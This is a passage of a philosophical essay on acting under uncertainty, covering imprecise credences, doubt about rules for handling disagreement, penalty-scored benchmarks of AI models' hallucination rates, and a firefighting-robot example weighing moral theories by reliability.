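Proportional rules also assume that the agent has a definite credence. Defenders of imprecise credences think that evidence sometimes justifies only a range. Suppose Jane, the donor torn between deworming and soup kitchens, can say only that her credence in the first theory is between 0.4 and 0.7. Proportional sharing then gives deworming between 40% and 70% of her budget, but her beliefs don't determine the exact share.

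Maximising expected value gives no definite answer either. At a credence of 0.4, a unit of money has an expected value of 2.6 if given to deworming and 3.4 if given to soup kitchens. At 0.7, the figures are 3.8 and 2.2. Maximality, a common rule for such cases, rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value at every credence in the range. Jane may therefore give everything to either charity, or divide the money however she likes.

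If she had a credence of exactly 0.5, she would be indifferent, and the slightest new evidence for the first theory would lead her to give her whole budget to deworming. But she has a range of credences, and if the evidence moves it to between 0.42 and 0.71, both charities remain permissible.

Critics reply that Jane must choose something, and that her choice will show which credence she is really using. Defenders answer that she can choose for other reasons. She might favour soup kitchens because she promised to support one, not because she thinks they are more likely to do the most good. Critics also suggest averaging over the range of credences, but Jane may have no better grounds for choosing the weights than she had for choosing a single credence.

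The ends of the range can be arbitrary too. Defenders admit this, but argue that a range still describes Jane's evidence better than one number does. That is a fair point about belief, but it barely helps Jane decide what to do. The rule permits more choices as her range widens, and it never requires her to hedge.

### Doubting the rule for doubt

An agent can also be wrong about how to handle its mistakes. Suppose Sam accepts the principle that he should become less confident when equally capable people disagree with him. Then he learns that many equally capable philosophers reject this principle. The principle now gives him a reason to doubt it. If he abandons it, he no longer has that reason, so he should apparently accept it again, and then doubt it again.

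Lasonen-Aarnio argues that adding more rules doesn't help. A rule with built-in exceptions can come into doubt, and so can a higher rule that ranks the others. A single rule that covered every possible situation would be too complicated for anyone to grasp. It would also have to be immune to doubt, and if that rule can be immune, it is unclear why Aisha's original reasons for believing she has enough fuel can't be.

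Adam Elga accepts that an agent's most basic principles must be exempt from the doubts they impose on everything else. Christensen thinks Sam should keep following the principle even while he rationally doubts it, because the principle doesn't require him to follow whatever rule he now finds most credible. Roush maintains that her approach gives an agent a principled point to stop second-guessing itself. Christensen's reply best suits an agent that has to act before the debate is over. But it has Sam act on a rule he partly disbelieves, and it doesn't help him choose between rival rules.

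The regress is less of a problem for the agent's estimates than for its choice of rule. Suppose an agent thinks its success rate is 80%, then starts to doubt that figure. If it now thinks 70% and 90% are equally likely, its expected success rate is still 80%. Further doubt changes the agent's credence only if the possible errors lie mostly on one side. They usually do when the estimate is close to 0% or 100%, so the possibility of a flaw can multiply an estimated risk of one in a billion but hardly changes an estimate of one in ten.

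### How well AI systems know what they don't know

People lack these records, but researchers can collect them for an AI model by asking it thousands of questions with known answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark of this kind in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in 42 subjects. A model may answer or respond that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a hard question than a right one.

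Many tests give a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model maximising its score should then answer every question, because even a wild guess might earn a point. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points and declining to answer costs nothing. A model with credence *p* in its best answer expects *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from giving it, which is above zero only if

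*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

A tester can therefore set the penalty to match the confidence at which answering should become worthwhile:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The benchmark's net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. As in the guessing game, a model does worse if it answers with probability equal to its confidence. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points if it answers, but only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 if it answers with probability 0.6.

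Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In autumn 2026 this rate varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, while Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

The rate can fall quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had a rate of 92%, and that GPT-6 Astra had a lower rate with no loss of accuracy. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. Comparisons over time are rough because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026. Even so, a model that declines far more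 of the questions it would have got wrong, and still answers as many correctly, must have some ability to tell which questions it would get wrong.

A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. The other published figures help show what a model gives up by declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% and its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

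| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable gave more correct answers, and someone who could easily check its answers might prefer it, but Carbon would be the better choice for someone who couldn't. The last row assumes that the models would give the same answers under a harsher penalty, though a well-calibrated model told about the penalty would decline to answer more often.

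### Reliability that varies with the situation

A single success rate can mislead an agent whose reliability depends on its circumstances. *Accounting for Context* applies this idea to ethical theories, using the example of a firefighting robot in a hospital where two rooms are on fire. The robot has time to deal with only one fire. One room contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that dozens of patients may need if a blockade of the country continues.

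The robot's initial credences, which here stand for the shares of the population that support each theory, are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule-based theory. Utilitarianism favours the insulin if the blockade lasts, and the rule-based theory favours the patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, but it has little time to think, and a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade will probably end soon. The designers therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by a reliability figure of 0.1 when the robot evaluates the insulin room. This gives 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to add up to 1. Another method in the paper replaces each credence with that theory's reliability figure if the figure is lower, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling.

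The credences for the patient's room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because the robot can easily predict what happens if it goes there. Using different credences for different actions can have a strange result, which the paper illustrates with two forms of utilitarianism:

| | Insulin room | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the first theory | 1 | 0 |
| Score on the second theory | 4 | 3 |
| Credences in the two theories | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.13, 0.87 |
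| Expected score | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the insulin room, yet the patient's room has the higher expected score. In their paper, Szabo and Modgil defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall, if more women apply to the most selective departments.

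The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. If the robot used either pair of credences for both rooms, the insulin room would score 1 point higher. In the original dilemma, the robot is unsure how long the blockade will last, which is a question of fact. It could lower the number of lives it expects the insulin to save without changing its credence in utilitarianism. It could also check its forecasts against later events to learn how far to trust its hurried predictions.
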